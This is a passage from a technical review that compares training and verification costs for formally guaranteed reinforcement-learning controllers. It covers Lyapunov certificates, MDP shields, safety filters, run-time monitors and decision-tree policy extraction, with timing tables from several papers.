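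Training has two stages. The first fits the policy and W using states from inside the estimated region and from just beyond its edge. Random sampling would rarely land in this region, which for a cart that balances a pole fills less than 1 percent of the final training box. The program simulates each motion for a fraction of a second and uses the network's estimate for the rest, much as PPO uses its critic. It also enlarges the box to include the states that successful motions reach. For the pendulum with the large torque limit, the box grew from ±1 radian and ±2 radians per second to ±30 radians and ±120 radians per second. The second stage is the counterexample-guided loop, with a gradient search as the attack.

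| System | State variables | Training | α,β-CROWN check | dReal check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 1,389 s | 3.9 s | 39,265 s |
| Double integrator | 2 | 1,336 s | 3.0 s | 359 s |
| Pendulum, torque up to 8.15 mgℓ | 2 | 3,045 s | 3.6 s | 1,480 s |
| Pendulum, torque up to 1.02 mgℓ | 2 | 1,394 s | 3.9 s | 1,709 s |
| Path tracking, large steering limit | 2 | 982 s | 3.8 s | 114 s |
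| Path tracking, small steering limit | 2 | 921 s | 3.7 s | 142 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 7,604 s | 76,443 s | No answer |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 6 | 17,756 s | 209,504 s (one property only) | None listed |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | 4,721 s (first stage only) | Not proved | None listed |

Training times are averages over repeated runs, and verification times are for single examples. Li and colleagues do not give the hardware, the network sizes or a time limit, so the times are most useful when compared with one another.

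With two state variables, finding a certificate took between 250 and 840 times as long as checking it with α,β-CROWN. With four, checking took longer. For the cart-pole, training took about 2 hours and verification took 21. For the planar quadrotor, training took 5 hours, and it took 58 hours to prove only that the system never leaves a certain set once it is inside, which is weaker than proving that it settles. The comparison also depends on the checker. With dReal, verification for the Van der Pol oscillator took 28 times as long as training.

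The paper describes its verification as 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal, but its table gives a range of 30 to 10,000. It describes its regions of attraction as 5 to 150,000 times larger than those of earlier methods, but the smallest improvement in the table is about 2.3 times, for the double integrator. The 150,000-fold improvement is for the planar quadrotor, where a gradient search found no counterexample but no verifier has proved the region. The largest improvement with a proof is about 330-fold, for the cart-pole. The earlier methods work in discrete time, so they solve a somewhat different problem.

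That difference matters for the quadrotor. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, from the year before, verified stability for its planar quadrotor in 1.1 hours. Verification took 8.9 hours for a version that senses the ground only through six distance measurements, because the proof also has to cover every error in the policy's estimate of the quadrotor's state, for a total of eight variables. Both proofs are in discrete time, so they don't require a bound on the gradient of V, and they cover much smaller regions.

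For the pendulum, training and verification together took about 1,400 seconds with the small torque limit and 3,050 with the large one, and the final check accounted for almost none of that time. PPO took about 83 seconds to learn to swing a pendulum up on an A100. If the machines were comparable, training and verifying the controller took roughly 17 to 37 times as long as PPO.

The counterexample loop took up a larger share of training time as the systems grew, from 3 percent for the pendulum with the large torque limit to 42 percent for the cart-pole and 68 percent for the planar quadrotor. For the quadrotor, the loop averaged 12,051 seconds with a standard deviation of 7,259, so two runs of the same program could easily differ by hours.

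Both stages were needed. On the cart-pole, policies from the first stage reached the target in every simulated run, but none passed verification. Starting directly with the loop produced no policies that worked, even in simulation.

### Using the shape of the network

A different verifier can change which certificates are practical to check. *Hyperlyve* (Wayment, Yarbrough and colleagues, 2026) presents one for a Lyapunov function V with a single hidden layer of ReLUs. The flat surfaces where the neurons switch on or off divide the state space into regions. V is linear within each region, so its lowest value there is at a corner, and the program can check that V is positive by evaluating it at the corners. The gradient of V is also constant within each region, so to check that V falls, the program only has to maximise a fixed combination of the system's equations there.

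They compared it with α,β-CROWN on a 64-core AMD EPYC 7662 processor and an A100 GPU, with a two-hour limit for each network.

| System | State variables | Neurons | Regions | Result | Hyperlyve | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent cubic equations | 10 | 20 | 1,024 | Valid | 115 s | 740 s |
| One oscillator | 2 | 10 | 55 | Valid | 2.0 s | 9.8 s |
| Two coupled oscillators | 4 | 50 | 14,474 | 3 counterexamples | 390 s | Timeout |
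| Two coupled oscillators | 4 | 80 | 1,021,050 | 574 counterexamples | 1,426 s | 1,458 s |
| Two coupled oscillators | 4 | 80 | 876,655 | Valid | 1,519 s | Timeout |

In the last case, α,β-CROWN had neither proved nor disproved anything after two hours. The form of the problem may be part of the reason. Both programs leave out a tiny box around the target, where V is too close to zero for rounded arithmetic. α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes, and the remaining region is not one, so Wayment and colleagues cut it into boxes and posed the two conditions separately on each. This makes 4p problems for p state variables, or 16 for the coupled oscillators. With the 50-neuron network, α,β-CROWN proved that V is positive everywhere and that it falls in seven of the eight boxes. It had not finished the eighth after 136 million branches.

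Hyperlyve's "valid" results, however, give weaker assurance than α,β-CROWN's bounds. Its optimiser is certain to find the true maximum only as the number of sampled points goes to infinity, so with a finite sample it could miss a violation. The paper nevertheless calls the method sound, and it lists replacing the optimiser with a formal method as future work. The test systems are also stable on their own and have no neural policy in the loop.

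The number of regions limits how well the approach scales. Eighty flat surfaces can divide a four-dimensional space into at most about 1.7 million regions, and a six-dimensional one into at most about 326 million. Hyperlyve needed about 1.7 milliseconds per region for the valid 80-neuron network. However, it returns a counterexample for every region that fails instead of stopping at the first, which could give the training loop many more counterexamples to learn from in each round.

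### A chain of certificates for a spacecraft

Mandal and colleagues study a task in which one spacecraft must reach another while obeying a speed limit that rises with the distance between them. This kind of limit kept reachability tools from verifying a docking policy. The model has four state variables, two for position and two for velocity.

They first trained policies of several sizes with PPO and ran each 4,000 times in simulation. All but the smallest docked in at least 99 percent of runs. The success rate for obeying the speed limit ranged from 5 to 100 percent, with no clear relation to network size. Docking took about 50 steps or more on average, so checking it by linking copies of the policy would need at least 50 copies, but the whiRL tool had stopped returning results at nine.

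Checking a certificate requires looking only one time step ahead. Its value must be at most 1 at every starting state and above 1 at every unsafe state. From any state where the value is at most 1, it must fall by at least a fixed amount at each step until the spacecraft docks. Mandal and colleagues set this amount to only one ten-millionth, so their proof guarantees that the spacecraft eventually docks but gives no useful limit on how long it takes.

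They used a policy with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, a certificate with two hidden layers of 30, and the verifier Marabou, on machines with eight-core Intel Xeon E5-2637 processors. Each run of the loop had a limit of 12 hours. With an ordinary certificate, only one run in 25 succeeded, and it was for starts within 1 metre of the target in each direction. The researchers then fixed the certificate's value in the goal and unsafe regions by hand, so that the network had to learn values only for the states in between. This extended the method to starts within 3 metres, although three of the five runs at that distance ran out of time, as did every run at 4 and 5 metres.

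The solution was to build the proof in stages. The first policy and certificate cover starting positions within 3 metres. A second pair covers starting positions within 5 metres, but the second policy only has to reach the region that the first certificate proved safe, where the first policy takes over. Further stages extend the region to 7, 9 and 11 metres. Each stage involves only its own networks and the certificate before it, so the problems given to the verifier do not keep growing.

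The five-stage chain took 20,641 seconds (5.7 hours), counting only the fastest of five runs at each stage. All 25 runs, including the three that reached the 12-hour limit, took about 85 hours of machine time. A similar chain that began at 2 metres and ended at 10 had no failed runs, and running each of its stages once would take about 10 hours on average.

### When the search fails

A loop that runs out of time proves nothing about the policy or the system. No run certified the spacecraft from 4 metres with a single certificate, but a chain of certificates worked from 11 metres. When Li and colleagues trained earlier methods on their own test systems, one produced a cart-pole certificate in one run out of five, while their method succeeded in all five.

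A counterexample to a certificate rules out that certificate, but it doesn't show that the policy is bad. For example, a system with two state variables that moves from (x, y) to (2y, 0) is stable, since it reaches zero within two steps from any start. The function x² + y² is not a Lyapunov function for this system, because the step from (0, 1) to (2, 0) raises its value from 1 to 4. But x² + 5y² is one, because its value after a step is 4y², which is lower except at zero.

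The 12-variable quadrotor may be a similar case. More than a million simulated runs from the claimed region all reached the target, so the policy may well work from every state in that region. Yet a longer gradient search could often still find states where the certificate's inequality fails. Zubov's formula supplies a certificate for the policy in principle, but a network of a given size may be unable to represent it, training may not find it, and verification may be too slow.

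A successful check can also mislead if the program checked the wrong statement. Li and colleagues found that the published code for *Neural Lyapunov Control* gives its path-tracking policy zero steering at the target, where the vehicle needs some steering to stay on the path. The target is therefore not an equilibrium of the closed loop, so the stability guarantee is unsound. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* reports that another method's code skipped parts of the region it was supposed to verify for a six-variable aircraft, and that the corrected version failed on that aircraft.

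## Synthesis and shields from an explicit model

The search for a certificate can fail even when the policy is good. If a system has finitely many states, a computer can skip that search and calculate the safest action in every state. This is a form of *synthesis*, which constructs a policy from a model and a specification. The model is usually a Markov decision process (MDP). The same calculation can produce a shield for a learned policy.

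Suppose a drone can be in three states: clear of obstacles, near a building, or crashed. When it is clear, it flies on, and at each step there is a 10 percent chance that the wind carries it near a building. There, it can hold its position or retreat. If it holds, it has a 95 percent chance of staying near the building and a 5 percent chance of crashing. If it retreats, it has a 90 percent chance of getting clear and a 10 percent chance of crashing.

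Let c_h and n_h be the lowest possible probabilities of a crash within h steps, starting clear and starting near a building. Both are zero for h = 0, and after that

$$c_h=0.9\,c_{h-1}+0.1\,n_{h-1},\qquad n_h=\min\{\,0.05+0.95\,n_{h-1},\;\;0.10+0.90\,c_{h-1}\}.$$

*Value iteration* applies these equations repeatedly, and each round uses the results of the one before.

| Steps left | Risk if it holds | Risk if it retreats | Safer action | Risk when clear |
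|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 10.0% | Hold | 0% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 10.0% | Hold | 0.5% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 10.5% | Retreat | 1.4% |
| 4 | 14.9% | 11.3% | Retreat | 2.3% |

With one or two steps left, the drone should hold. With more, it should retreat, because holding exposes it to the same 5 percent risk again at the next step. The fourth column lists the policy, and the risks beside it are exact for this model, so no separate verification is necessary.

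Every step here carries some risk, so a crash becomes almost certain over a long enough flight. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends a finite horizon for many such systems, for example the length of the mission or the life of the battery.

Each round of value iteration passes once over the states and actions, so the amount of computation is more predictable than in a counterexample-guided loop, which may need any number of rounds. Value iteration becomes difficult when the model has many states.

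### How the number of states grows

A model with k variables that can each take v values has up to v^k states. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) tests a verification tool of the same name on an agent that must avoid two moving obstacles on a square grid. The agent and each obstacle have two coordinates, so the model has six variables. Under a trained policy, it has exactly 10^6 states on a 10 by 10 grid, 11^6 (about 1.8 million) on an 11 by 11 grid and 12^6 (about 3 million) on a 12 by 12 grid. A third obstacle on the smallest grid would raise the number to 100 million. Computer scientists call this growth *state explosion*.

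The number of actions can grow in the same way. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) models the maintenance of three bridges that share a budget. Each bridge has a condition from 0 to 9 and four maintenance options, so there are 4^3 = 64 joint actions, one of which the budget rules out. A fourth bridge would multiply the number of states by up to ten and the number of joint actions by four.

The formula v^k gives an upper limit on the number of states, and real models can be much smaller. *COOL-MC* (2026) models a blood bank that orders platelets, using eight variables with 12.4 billion combinations of values. The model contains only 1,684,220 states, largely because the total stock cannot exceed 30 units. A designer can also leave out variables that do not affect safety, such as a drone's destination. According to Könighofer and colleagues, current methods can compute shields for environments with billions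 of states, though real applications may have far more.

To apply the method to a continuous system, an engineer must first divide the state space into cells, so the method has the same limits as a Hamilton–Jacobi grid.

### What a richer specification costs

"Never crash" is among the simplest specifications. *Linear temporal logic* (LTL) can express more complicated ones, using operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an office robot that must visit two offices again and again, never enter the conference room while it is occupied, and visit the break room at least once.

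A synthesis program translates such a rule into an *automaton*, a machine that tracks how much of the task is complete. Manganaris and colleagues show one with three states for the two offices. The program then pairs every state of the robot with every state of the automaton, which in this case triples the size of the model. For a long formula, the automaton can be much larger than the model of the robot.

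Pnueli and Rosner showed in *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module* (1989) that synthesis from LTL can take time that is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. For example, 2^(2^n) is 256 for n = 3 and about 4 billion for n = 5. In *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (2006), Piterman, Pnueli and Sa'ar identified a fragment of LTL, which they called GR(1), for which synthesis takes much less computation. It covers rules of the form "if the environment keeps doing certain things, the system must keep doing certain others", such as a requirement that a robot keep delivering parcels as long as doors keep opening.

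| Problem | Worst-case computation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk of reaching a bad state within h steps of an MDP | Proportional to states × actions × h | Könighofer and colleagues |
| Avoiding bad states whatever the environment does | Proportional to the size of the model | Könighofer and colleagues |
| GR(1) synthesis | Cube of the number of states | Piterman, Pnueli and Sa'ar |
| LTL synthesis | Doubly exponential in the length of the formula | Pnueli and Rosner |
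| Policies for partially observed MDPs | Hard, and for some problems no algorithm exists | Könighofer and colleagues |

The first three results appear to require little computation only because they are expressed in terms of the number of states, which already grows as v^k. In the last row, the policy cannot observe the exact state, as when a drone's position must be estimated from camera images. Könighofer and colleagues note that conservative shields are still possible in such cases, if they are allowed to block some safe actions as well as all the unsafe ones.

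### Checking one policy instead of finding the best

Finding the best policy requires the full model, with every action in every state, but a trained policy can be checked using only the part of the model it can reach. COOL-MC starts from the initial state, runs the neural network once to get its action, and adds the states to which that action can lead. It repeats this for each new state until it finds no new ones. The result is a *Markov chain*, a model with probabilities but no choices, which COOL-MC passes to Storm, a standard program for checking probabilistic models. The method works for a network of any size or type because COOL-MC only runs the network and does not have to bound its output.

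*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) applies the same tool to a benchmark about patients in intensive care.

| Task | States in full model | Transitions in full model | States under one policy | Transitions under one policy | Time to build and check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 8,576 | 39,608 | 252 | 507 | 4.8 s |
| Two obstacles, 10 × 10 | 1,077,628 | 119 million | 1,000,000 | 29 million | 3,332 s |
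| Two obstacles, 12 × 12 | 3,148,444 | 360 million | 2,985,984 | 89 million | Check failed after 6,619 s of building |
| Three bridges | 156,579 | 51 million | 27,856 | 227,468 | 51 s |
| Platelet orders | 1,684,220 | 20 million | 5,209 | 41,987 | Not given |
| Sepsis treatment | 717 | 112,821 | 717 | 35,045 | Not given |

The first three rows come from a laptop with 8 GB of memory and an Intel Core i7-8750H processor, and the others from an AMD Ryzen 7 7735HS with 16 GB. The bridge and sepsis policies have four layers of 512 neurons, and the platelet policy has three layers of 256.

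How much smaller the model becomes under a fixed policy varies widely. The platelet policy reaches 0.3 percent of the states in the full model, while the obstacle policy reaches 93 percent, since the obstacles can move almost anywhere whatever the agent does. Fixing the obstacle policy still removes three quarters of the transitions, which was enough for Storm to check the 10 by 10 and 11 by 11 grids, although it had run out of memory on the full 10 by 10 model. The 12 by 12 grid was too large even with a fixed policy.

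Most of the time goes into building the chain. On the 10 by 10 grid, building took 3,106 seconds, or about 3 milliseconds per state, and checking took 226 seconds. The number of states is not the only factor that affects the time. In Gross's bridge study, one query about running out of money took 44 seconds in one run and 57 in another on the same chain of 27,033 states. When the tool altered one of the policy's inputs, a chain of 18,218 states took 1,788 seconds.

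These checks can run the network fewer times than training does. The platelet policy was trained for 25,000 episodes of up to 200 steps, so it chose an action up to 5 million times during training. The check required its action in only 5,209 states. Shah's guess that a guarantee requires far more queries than training may therefore not hold for small finite models.

A policy that has been checked may still be far from the safest one. The platelet policy has a 2.9 percent chance of running out of stock within 200 steps, compared with about 3 in 10 billion for the best policy on the full model. The trained bridge policy lets a bridge fail with a probability of 3.55 percent, while the lowest possible probability is zero. These gaps overstate how badly training went, because each optimal policy was computed to minimize only that one risk, while the trained platelet policy also had to avoid wasting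 blood and the trained bridge policy also had to save money. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026) shows the same effect in a board game about picking fruit before a raven arrives. A policy computed to win the game picks all the cherries with a probability of 77 percent, whereas one computed only to pick all the cherries does so with a probability of 91 percent.

The sepsis model is small enough for Storm to compute the best policy exactly, which gives a survival probability of 87.5 percent. A neural network then learned to imitate that policy, trained further with PPO under a shield, and matched the optimum. The trained network takes 47 measurements of a patient as input, so it can be applied to patients outside the model, whereas the synthesised policy only lists actions for 717 numbered states. Neither policy is fit for medical use, as the benchmark's creators warn.

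### A shield as a game solved in advance

A shield only has to rule out dangerous actions, not find the best one. For an absolute guarantee, the usual method is to solve a *safety game*, in which the environment acts as an opponent that tries to cause a violation. The solver starts with the set of unsafe states. It then adds every state where, whatever action the policy takes, the environment has a reply that leads into the set, and repeats this step until the set stops growing. From any state outside the final set, the policy has an action that keeps it outside, however the environment replies.

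In Könighofer and colleagues' example, a drone moves one cell at a time between buildings. If it is beside a building and can go only north or east, the wind can turn either move into a north-easterly one that ends in the building. That cell is therefore dangerous even though the drone has not hit anything. The next round may mark cells from which the wind can force the drone into this one.

If no action is completely safe, a shield can instead block actions whose risk, as computed by value iteration, exceeds a set limit. In the three-state example with four steps left, a limit of 12 percent would block holding, which has a risk of 14.9 percent, and allow retreating, which has a risk of 11.3 percent.

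*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes TempestPy, a library that calculates all these risks once, before training, and stores them. The program then only has to look them up during training and use. A *pre-shield* gives the policy a list of permitted actions to choose from, while a *post-shield* replaces the policy's chosen action if it is too risky. When every action exceeds the risk limit, TempestPy's pre-shield allows only the least risky ones.

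The table of risks takes memory rather than time. For the platelet model, storing a four-byte number for each of the 31 possible orders in every state would take about 210 MB.

A shield that limits the risk of each action can still allow a higher risk over the whole run. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a system that offers the same two actions four times in a row, one harmless and one with a 10 percent chance of failure. If the total risk must stay within 10 percent, a shield allows the risky action at every step, because the policy could choose the harmless one from then on. A policy that takes the risky action all four times fails with probability 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34 percent.

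*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) proves that no shield can guarantee a limit on risk without blocking some safe policies. In its counterexample, the system moves to one of two states with equal probability. Each state has a harmless action and a disastrous one, and the total risk may be at most 50 percent. A policy that takes the disastrous action in only one state meets the limit, but a policy that takes it in both exceeds the limit. The shield has information only about the state the system actually reached, so it cannot distinguish these policies. The paper also constructs shields that keep to the limit by taking past actions into account, but they may need a large collection of recorded runs before they stop blocking too much.

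### Faster learning or slower learning

Since a shield can be active during training, it affects C_train as well as the cost of the guarantee. Könighofer and colleagues used PPO to train a drone to deliver packages while another drone tried to collide with it. Without a shield, the drone eventually learned to avoid collisions. With a shield, it never collided, earned a similar reward, and learned the task in a fraction of the steps, averaged over five runs. It learned faster because the shield already handled the hard part of the task, which was avoiding the other drone.

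In a second task, the wind had a 5 percent chance of moving the drone off course at each step, and the shields covered the next 20 steps. Shields that allowed a risk of 3 or 5 percent led to faster learning and a higher reward than no shield. A shield that allowed no risk forced the drone to fly around a building, which lowered its final reward. The article reports rewards and collisions but not how long the shields took to compute, so it does not show whether the faster learning saved more time than computing them took.

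*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) reports that shielding took less than 15 percent of training time in every experiment, even with unoptimised Python code. Most of that time went into estimating unknown properties of the system from measurements. At 15 percent, training with a shield is faster overall if it needs at least about 15 percent fewer steps, not counting any work done before training.

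Some shields slow learning. A post-shield can disrupt it by executing one action while the algorithm credits the reward to another, so Könighofer and colleagues advise assigning the reward to the action the drone took. A strict shield may also prevent the policy from exploring states that would be useful for learning. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) acknowledges that its shield may make training slower than with other safe methods because it enlarges the set of states and actions from which the policy learns.

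### The cost of each decision

Looking up a stored risk takes almost no time, but a continuous system has no finite table of risks. Its shield must therefore compute something at every step before the next action is due. The pendulum's motor updates every 50 milliseconds, and the four-legged robots that Rudin and colleagues trained update every 20.

A *safety filter* takes the policy's proposed action u₀ and finds the closest action u that satisfies a barrier condition. If the equations of motion are linear in the action, the condition has the form a·u ≥ b, where a and b depend on the current state. With a single condition and no limits on the action, the answer is

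$$u=u_0+\frac{\max(0,\;b-a\cdot u_0)}{\lVert a\rVert^2}\,a.$$

The filter takes a handful of multiplications at each step if there is only one condition and no torque limits. Otherwise, it has to solve a small optimisation problem at each step. In both cases, somebody must first find a valid barrier function, which can take far more computation than the filter ever will.

Another option is to keep a verified *backup policy*. Before each action, the program predicts where the action leads and whether the backup policy could bring the system to safety from there. If it could, the system takes the action. Otherwise, the system switches to the backup, which the previous check showed to be safe. If the recovery takes 20 steps, a simple version of this check evaluates the model 21 times per decision. If the model is uncertain, the program must compute the set of states the system could reach instead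 of a single prediction, which takes more computation.

Published latencies for these methods can be very short. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* uses a backup policy, and its decisions take about 1 percent of a 50-millisecond control period or 2 to 3 percent of a 20-millisecond one. Weekly and Bayen's method takes 16 milliseconds to recompute a four-variable safe region, which would use about a third of the longer period and 80 percent of the shorter one.

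Shields based on logical formulas can be much slower than the policy they protect. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) measured this on a commercial laptop in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used PPO to train more than 250 policies on each of two navigation tasks and kept the five best for each task. On the simpler task, Particle World, these five had no collisions in 100 random trials, but a verifier found that every one would hit a wall on some inputs. A shield with 1,000 formulas prevented all collisions but made an episode take 31 to 40 times as much computing time. Most of that time went into checking actions that the shield left unchanged, since it changed only 5 to 11 percent of them.

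One solution is to find out in advance where the policy needs no shield. A sampling program first divides the inputs into regions that look safe or unsafe. The verifier Marabou then tries to prove that each apparently safe region is safe. During operation, the shield runs only in the remaining regions.

| Stage for Particle World | Time per policy |
|---|---|
| Dividing the inputs by sampling | 4 to 8 minutes |
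| Proving regions safe with Marabou | 1.4 to 2.3 hours |
| Grouping the unsafe regions | 12 seconds to 4 minutes |
| Synthesising the shield | 2.69 seconds |

These stages ran on a cluster with 160 processors, with a three-hour limit on each Marabou query. With the results, the shield was active in 29 to 45 percent of steps, and episodes took 13 to 22 times as long as without a shield. On the second task, a robot finding its way without a map, the slowdown fell from 4.4–4.8 times to 1.5–3.6 times. Corsi and colleagues skipped the formal proofs for that task to save time, so the reduced shield has only a statistical guarantee.

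Whether the advance work saves computation depends on how long the policy runs. Suppose the unshielded policy takes 0.1 milliseconds per decision. For the policy whose slowdown fell from 40 to 14.1 times, the advance work then saves 2.6 milliseconds per decision. The policy would save as much time as the proofs took, 1.44 hours, after 2 million decisions, or 28 hours of operation at 20 decisions a second. If all 160 processors were busy throughout the proofs, saving as much processor time as they used would take about half a year of operation. Meeting deadlines may be a better reason for the advance work. At the same assumed speed, a decision takes 4 milliseconds with the full shield and 1.4 with the reduced one, so only the reduced shield would be fast enough for a machine that acts every 2 milliseconds.

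### From a proof to a run-time monitor

A proof by algebra can cover a continuous system without dividing it into cells. Fulton and Platzer take this approach in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), with a method called Justified Speculative Control. An engineer writes the equations of motion and a set of permitted actions, then proves in the theorem prover KeYmaera X that every permitted action is safe. The tool ModelPlex turns the proof into two short tests that run alongside the learning program. The *controller monitor* checks whether an action is among those proved safe, and the *model monitor* checks whether the last movement matched the equations.

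Their example is a car that follows another. Let r be the gap between them and v the rate at which it grows. The follower can increase v at rate A by braking, or reduce it at rate B by speeding up, and it may have to wait up to T seconds before it can choose again. The controller monitor allows it to speed up only if

$$r+vT-\tfrac12BT^2-\frac{(v-BT)^2}{2A}\;\ge\;0.$$

The first three terms are the gap after T seconds of speeding up, and the last term is the distance the follower then needs to stop closing in. With v = 0, T = 1, B = 2 and A = 4, the left side is r − 1.5, so the follower may speed up only if the gap is at least 1.5. The proof covers all positive values of A, B and T and every gap and speed the model allows. Each check takes about a dozen arithmetic operations. Fulton and Platzer give no computing times for the proof. The proof also requires human expertise, which the overhead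 ratio does not count.

One policy was trained for 100,000 steps with the monitors and another without them, and both were then tested from 12,848 starting states. The policy trained without the monitors crashed from 10,492 of these states. The policy trained with them never crashed, but it lost the lead car from 96 percent of the states and followed at a steady distance from only 473, compared with 72 for the other policy.

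When the model monitor detects a movement that does not fit the equations, the proof no longer applies, and the program lets the policy try any action. To test this situation, Fulton and Platzer gave the gap a 5 percent chance of suddenly shrinking by two units. Between 3 and 7 starts then led to crashes, depending on how long the policy had trained. In a separate comparison, raising the chance to 50 percent led to crashes from 41 starts. Rewarding the policy for returning to states that the model describes reduced that number to 34.

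### What the model costs

All these guarantees apply to the model. If retreating from a building really carried a 15 percent risk of crashing instead of the model's 10, the shield with the 12 percent limit would still allow it, because the shield's table would put the four-step risk at 11 percent when the true value was 16. Könighofer and colleagues add that a shield cannot protect against a vision system that fails to recognise an obstacle if the model assumes that the system always recognises obstacles.

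Measuring the probabilities can take a lot of data. To estimate a crash rate of 10 percent to within one percentage point, with 95 percent confidence, an engineer needs about 3,500 trials, about 350 of which would end in a crash. A simulator can run these trials easily, but the guarantee then applies to the simulator. The sepsis model relied on the records of about 17,000 patients from 2001 to 2012. It has 716 patient states and 25 treatments, which makes up to 17,900 combinations to estimate, or about one per patient, although each record covers several decisions. For the bridges, Gross had to invent many of the deterioration rates and warns against relying on the absolute risks.

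Writing the model also takes skilled labour. According to Pranger and Könighofer, an engineer must know a specialised modelling language and decide which details can be left out without weakening the guarantee. TempestPy generates the model automatically only for a family of small grid worlds. Even then, the engineer must supply a function that maps the policy's observations to model states, and a mistake in that function would make the shield look up the wrong risks.

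Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, argues that synthesis is impractical in the open-ended settings where learning does best, because it needs explicit finite models and exploring them takes too much computation. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) responds to the need for a model by estimating one during training. It recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes, which adds repeated computation to training, and the shield's early decisions rest on the least data.

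## Training a policy so that it is cheaper to verify

Training can make a policy for the same task much easier to verify, as CORA's times for the two navigation policies showed. An engineer can therefore use more computation in training so that verification needs less, which raises C_search and lowers C_check. This saves computation overall if the extra training takes less time than it removes from later checks, including checks that would otherwise have timed out. However, the policy may earn less reward, because the best-performing policy is not always easy to analyse.

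Training a policy jointly with its certificate, as in the loop Mandal and colleagues ran for their spacecraft, is one way to reduce the computation needed for verification. Other methods choose a simpler kind of policy or use a verifier's results to guide training.

### From a network to a decision tree

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) adds a step after ordinary training. Its algorithm, VIPER, trains a decision tree to imitate the trained network. The tree chooses an action through a series of comparisons such as "is the pole's angle below 0.02?", so it divides the state space into boxes and takes the same action throughout each box. A verifier can describe such a policy exactly with linear inequalities.

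If a tree learns only from states that the network visits, one mistake can take it to a state unlike any in its training data. VIPER therefore repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits. The current policy is the network in the first round and the latest tree after that.
2. Label each state with the action the network would take there, and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
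3. Draw a training set from all the data, choosing each state with a probability proportional to the weight w(s) below.
4. Fit a new tree to this set with CART, a standard algorithm for decision trees.

At the end, VIPER keeps the tree that performs best in tests. The weight is

$$w(s)=V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a),$$

where V(s) is the reward still to come if the network acts from state s, and Q(s, a) is the reward still to come if the first action is a and the network acts after that. Suppose a cart-pole is almost upright, and the network expects a reward of 200 after the better push and 199 after the worse one. The weight is 1. If the pole is about to fall and the two figures are 150 and 10, the weight is 140. The second state then appears about 140 times as often in the training set, so the tree uses more of its branches where a mistake would be expensive.

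The older algorithm DAGGER uses the same loop without the weights and needs much larger trees to reach the same score in Pong.

| Score in Atari Pong (maximum 21) | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAGGER |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

Gaining the last point of the score makes VIPER's tree six times as large, so an engineer who could accept a score of 20 would have a much smaller policy to verify. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees are still not the best possible compromise between size and performance.

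Bastani and colleagues verified four trees, each of which earned the maximum reward in tests.

| Task | State variables | Nodes | What the check established | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 7 | 769 | How far one state can change before the action does | Under 2.9 s per state |
| Simplified Pong | 5 | 31 | The player never loses, after a repair | Under 5 s |
| Cart-pole moving right | 4 | 3 | The pole stays up for ten steps | 1.5 s |
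| Cart-pole standing still | 4 | 3 | The pole settles upright from nearby states | 3.9 s |

The Atari check ran on a 2.5 GHz Intel Core i7 processor. Reluplex, run for comparison on a neural network at the same five states, took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of them and reached the one-hour limit on the fifth. The comparison is only approximate, because the network behind the tree takes images as input and a separate one was trained for Reluplex. It is also dated, because newer verifiers are far faster than Reluplex.

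In simplified Pong, the solver Z3 found a case where the tree policy loses, which had not come up in 50 test games. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can move back and forth and miss it. The original network did not lose from that start, so copying it into a tree had introduced the error. Either adding one node at the top of the tree or making the paddle one unit longer fixed the problem. Z3 then proved that the ball always gets back to the upper half of the screen within 40 steps. The same argument applies each time it returns, so the player never loses.

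The cart-pole proofs are weaker because they replace the equations of motion with approximations. The stability proof also needed a different teacher, because the reward did not require the pole to settle and the trained network only kept it up. Bastani and colleagues instead copied a classical controller computed from the equations, so this policy did not come from model-free training.

Copying the Atari policy took 80 rounds of 10 games each, which should add little to the computation needed to train the network. But harder tasks need larger trees. For a simulated running robot called half-cheetah, the tree had 9,757 nodes, and Bastani and colleagues did not verify it. The tree scored 4,014, about 4 percent below the 4,189 of the PPO network it copied.

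### Training on boxes of states

*Trainify*, by Jin, Tian and colleagues, keeps the neural network but changes its input. The method divides the state space into boxes before training. The network receives the lower and upper limits of the current box instead of the exact state, so it takes the same action everywhere in the box.

Verification is much simpler when the policy takes the same action throughout each box of states. The verifier runs the network once per box to get the action, then uses the equations of motion to bound where that action can lead. For example, if a car's position is between 0 and 0.2 and it moves forward by at most 0.02 in one step, its next position is between 0 and 0.22. Every box that overlaps this range is a possible next box. Repeating the calculation for each box gives a finite model, which a standard program can check.

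If the check fails, Trainify splits the boxes where the violation occurred and trains again. It splits only along variables that appear in the specification, to limit the number of new boxes. It does not test whether a violation is real or comes from the loose bounds, so some rounds of training may be unnecessary.

The table shows average times per round on a workstation with a 32-core AMD Threadripper processor. The last two columns are for ordinary training followed by verification with Verisig 2.0, which bounds the network itself.

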